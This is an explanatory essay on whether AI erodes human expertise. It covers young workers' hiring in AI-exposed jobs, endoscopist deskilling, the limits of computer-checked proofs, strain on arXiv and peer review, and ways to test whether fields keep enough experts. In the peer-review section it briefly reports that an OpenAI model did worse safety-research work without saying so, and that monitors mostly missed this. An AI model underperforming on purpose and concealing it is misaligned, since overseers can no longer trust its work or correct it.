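Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11 per cent, from 100 to 89. If it had kept pace with the other occupations, it would have risen to 110, which makes the actual figure 19 per cent lower. Most headlines use the 19 per cent figure, which combines the fall in exposed occupations with the growth in the others.

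The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025, and there is no similar gap among experienced workers. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

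In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, the three economists suggest that AI is best at using knowledge that people have already written down. Beginners have this kind of knowledge from their education, whereas experienced workers also have knowledge that comes only from practice. If that's right, AI is replacing people just when they would have started to acquire the knowledge it lacks.

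The economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education requirements, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Working from home is a rival explanation. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler separated the effects of AI and remote work, the effect of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, but the gap they had found remained, so the disagreement isn't settled.

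The Canadian evidence is also mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that the number of employees aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5 per cent between November 2022 and December 2025, with no significant difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. The number aged 30 to 49 grew by 10 per cent. In coding jobs, however, nearly all the growth was among people aged 30 to 49, while the number under 30 stagnated. A problem among new graduates could easily go unnoticed in an age group that includes teenagers working in shops. But a later study by Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

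The Bank of Canada estimated how much AI exposure affected unemployed people's chances of finding work, across all ages. It compared people from a job fully exposed to AI with people from a job with no exposure, which exaggerates the contrast because no real job is at either extreme. In 2015–19, people from the fully exposed job would have been 2.2 percentage points less likely to find work. By 2025 the difference was 13.9 points. The chance of losing or leaving a job hardly differed in either period. The pandemic, immigration and changes in trade all affected the labour market between those dates, so the Bank treats its results only as early signals.

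There is therefore good evidence that young people are finding it harder to get started, at least in the United States, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. A field that takes on too few beginners will run short of experts whatever the cause, though the remedy may depend on it. Bringing beginners into the office might help if remote work is to blame, but if AI is, somebody probably has to fund training that used to pay for itself.

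Most of the jobs in these studies are outside research. Having fewer beginners in customer service may be hard on the people who wanted those jobs, but it threatens people's ability to check proofs much less than having fewer beginners in research would.

### Endoscopists without their AI

People already trained may lose skill too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for only some examinations, depending on the date.

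The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. One plausible explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for prompts and searched less carefully without them.

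But the last row of the table shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, so something else may have changed as well. The centres recorded 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors lost a skill or only a habit of attention that they could soon recover.

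The study is a good reason to test for the same problem elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that AI makes experts worse. If AI does make them worse, a hospital might not notice while the AI worked well. The harm would come when the AI failed, or when a doctor had to decide whether it had missed something.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Mathematics has a partial answer to this problem, because a computer can check a formal proof without a mathematician's help. The checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics), definitions or earlier steps. If the checker works correctly, the theorem as written follows from the axioms.

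The words "exactly as written" matter. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that if n is greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy:

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Mathematicians take Fermat's Last Theorem to be about whole numbers from 1 upwards. If the formal version also allows 0, it is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could then produce a correct, computer-checked disproof of the formal version, even though the theorem itself is true.

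That mistake would be easy to notice, because everyone knows the theorem is true. A mistake that makes a theorem trivial is harder to notice. For example, a checker would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square. There are no such primes, so the claim has no exceptions, but we learn nothing from it. In an advanced field, an AI could prove an impressive theorem about objects that can't exist, and it might take a specialist to see why the proof was so easy.

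Mistakes can also be hidden in definitions, which people often import from a shared library without reading them. Klowden and Tao mention that somebody could even sabotage a library by subtly changing a definition.

Formal proof still saves a lot of checking. Nobody had to read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but specialists had to understand the statement and its definitions.

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting or what else the method might prove. Experienced mathematicians often get a first impression of an argument before checking its steps, which Klowden and Tao compare to a smell. A clear strategy makes them more confident that they could repair a small error and suggests where else the idea might work. An AI trained only to produce valid proofs could write "odorless" ones, which are correct but give readers little insight. The Fields medallists'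 declaration raised a similar worry about understanding.

Most research has no equivalent of a formal proof. A computer can check the statistics in a drug trial, for example, but not whether the researchers chose suitable patients or recorded the results honestly.

### More papers than people can judge

Much of this judging happens when researchers submit papers, which AI has made much easier to write. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each author to two new papers a month.

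The cap is good evidence that arXiv is under strain, because it limits each researcher to two papers a month regardless of their quality. arXiv would have little need for such a rule if it had enough people to separate good papers from bad.

arXiv had earlier tightened its rules for review articles and position papers in computer science, relying on peer review elsewhere to sort them, as The Decoder reports. That passes the work to reviewers who are also overloaded. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes machine-learning conferences with tens of thousands of submissions each, among them polished papers of low quality that get surprisingly far before anyone notices. It argues that the main purpose of peer review is to direct researchers' limited attention to the most promising work. Automatic checks could remove papers with errors, but reviewers would still have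 to decide which of the correct ones deserve attention.

Some poor work contains no error for a checker to find. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. To notice such a problem, a reviewer has to know how good the work could have been, and people who have done similar research are more likely to know that.

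### Can AI teach and check instead?

AI may also help solve these problems. Baker uses it to understand mathematical ideas that interest him, and calls it "a tremendously useful tool" for improving human understanding. A student who is stuck could get an explanation at once instead of waiting a week for a supervisor. Professional Go players improved their opening moves after they began studying with programs stronger than any person.

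But Go players also compete without the program, so they soon find out what they have learned. A student who hands in an AI's answers has no such test, and Klowden and Tao report that many students already turn to AI almost immediately. AI will probably be a good teacher for people who have to work without it some of the time. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* therefore recommends that junior researchers write some papers without AI, much as children learn arithmetic before they use calculators. Universities would have to reward this, because otherwise a student who wrote one paper without AI may lose a job to one who wrote five with it.

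AI can also check other AI's work, but the benefit depends on whether both make the same mistakes. Suppose one system gets 10 per cent of its results wrong and a second system misses 10 per cent of those errors. Then 1 per cent of the results contain an undetected error. If the two systems learned from similar data and the second misses 60 per cent of the errors, that figure rises to 6 per cent. Measuring how many errors the second system misses requires an independent check, such as an experiment or a person who can check a sample.

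People have also safely let many skills lapse. Compilers are programs that translate a programmer's code into the detailed instructions a processor carries out. After they spread in the early 1960s, most programmers stopped writing those instructions themselves. The best programmers still understood compilers well enough to judge whether a program would run correctly and fast, and people wrote far more ambitious software.

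Compilers are a strong precedent, but they had two advantages. Programmers could test the finished program, so many mistakes showed up quickly, and some specialists still knew how to write and repair compilers. A mistaken medical finding may do harm for years before anyone traces it. Letting the skill of checking proofs lapse would be safer, as long as some people can still read the statements being proved, because formal checkers are very reliable.

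### How to tell whether a field has enough experts

The number of people in a field is a poor guide to whether it is still training successors. If careers last forty years, a field that stops recruiting still has about three-quarters of its members ten years later.

A better test would be to give researchers AI-written work containing deliberate mistakes and see how many they find without help. Repeating the test every year would show whether a field's members were losing the skill. If researchers in their fifties found most of the mistakes and those in their thirties found few, the field would lack successors to its current experts. Hospitals could similarly have doctors do some examinations without AI and track how much they find, as long as patients are no worse off.

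It also matters whether, and how quickly, people outside the company that produced a major result can explain it. If the number of important results that no outsider understands keeps growing, the field has too few experts or is using their time badly.

Checking by itself may not take many people. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen results and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all results are wrong, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If each result takes two days to check, the sample takes 600 working days, which is less than a year's work for three people. A field with thousands of researchers could therefore shrink greatly and still check samples of AI's work.

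But it would need more people than this calculation suggests. A small sample can easily miss a rare but very harmful error, and fields such as mathematics and biology have many specialities that each need their own experts. A field also has to train more beginners than it will eventually need, because nobody can tell at the start which of them will become good judges.

The tests could also show that a field no longer needs human checkers. If experts found nothing that AI checkers had missed, and usually made the work worse when they overruled the AI, keeping the experts as a safeguard would waste money. A field can find this out only while it still has experts good enough for a fair comparison.
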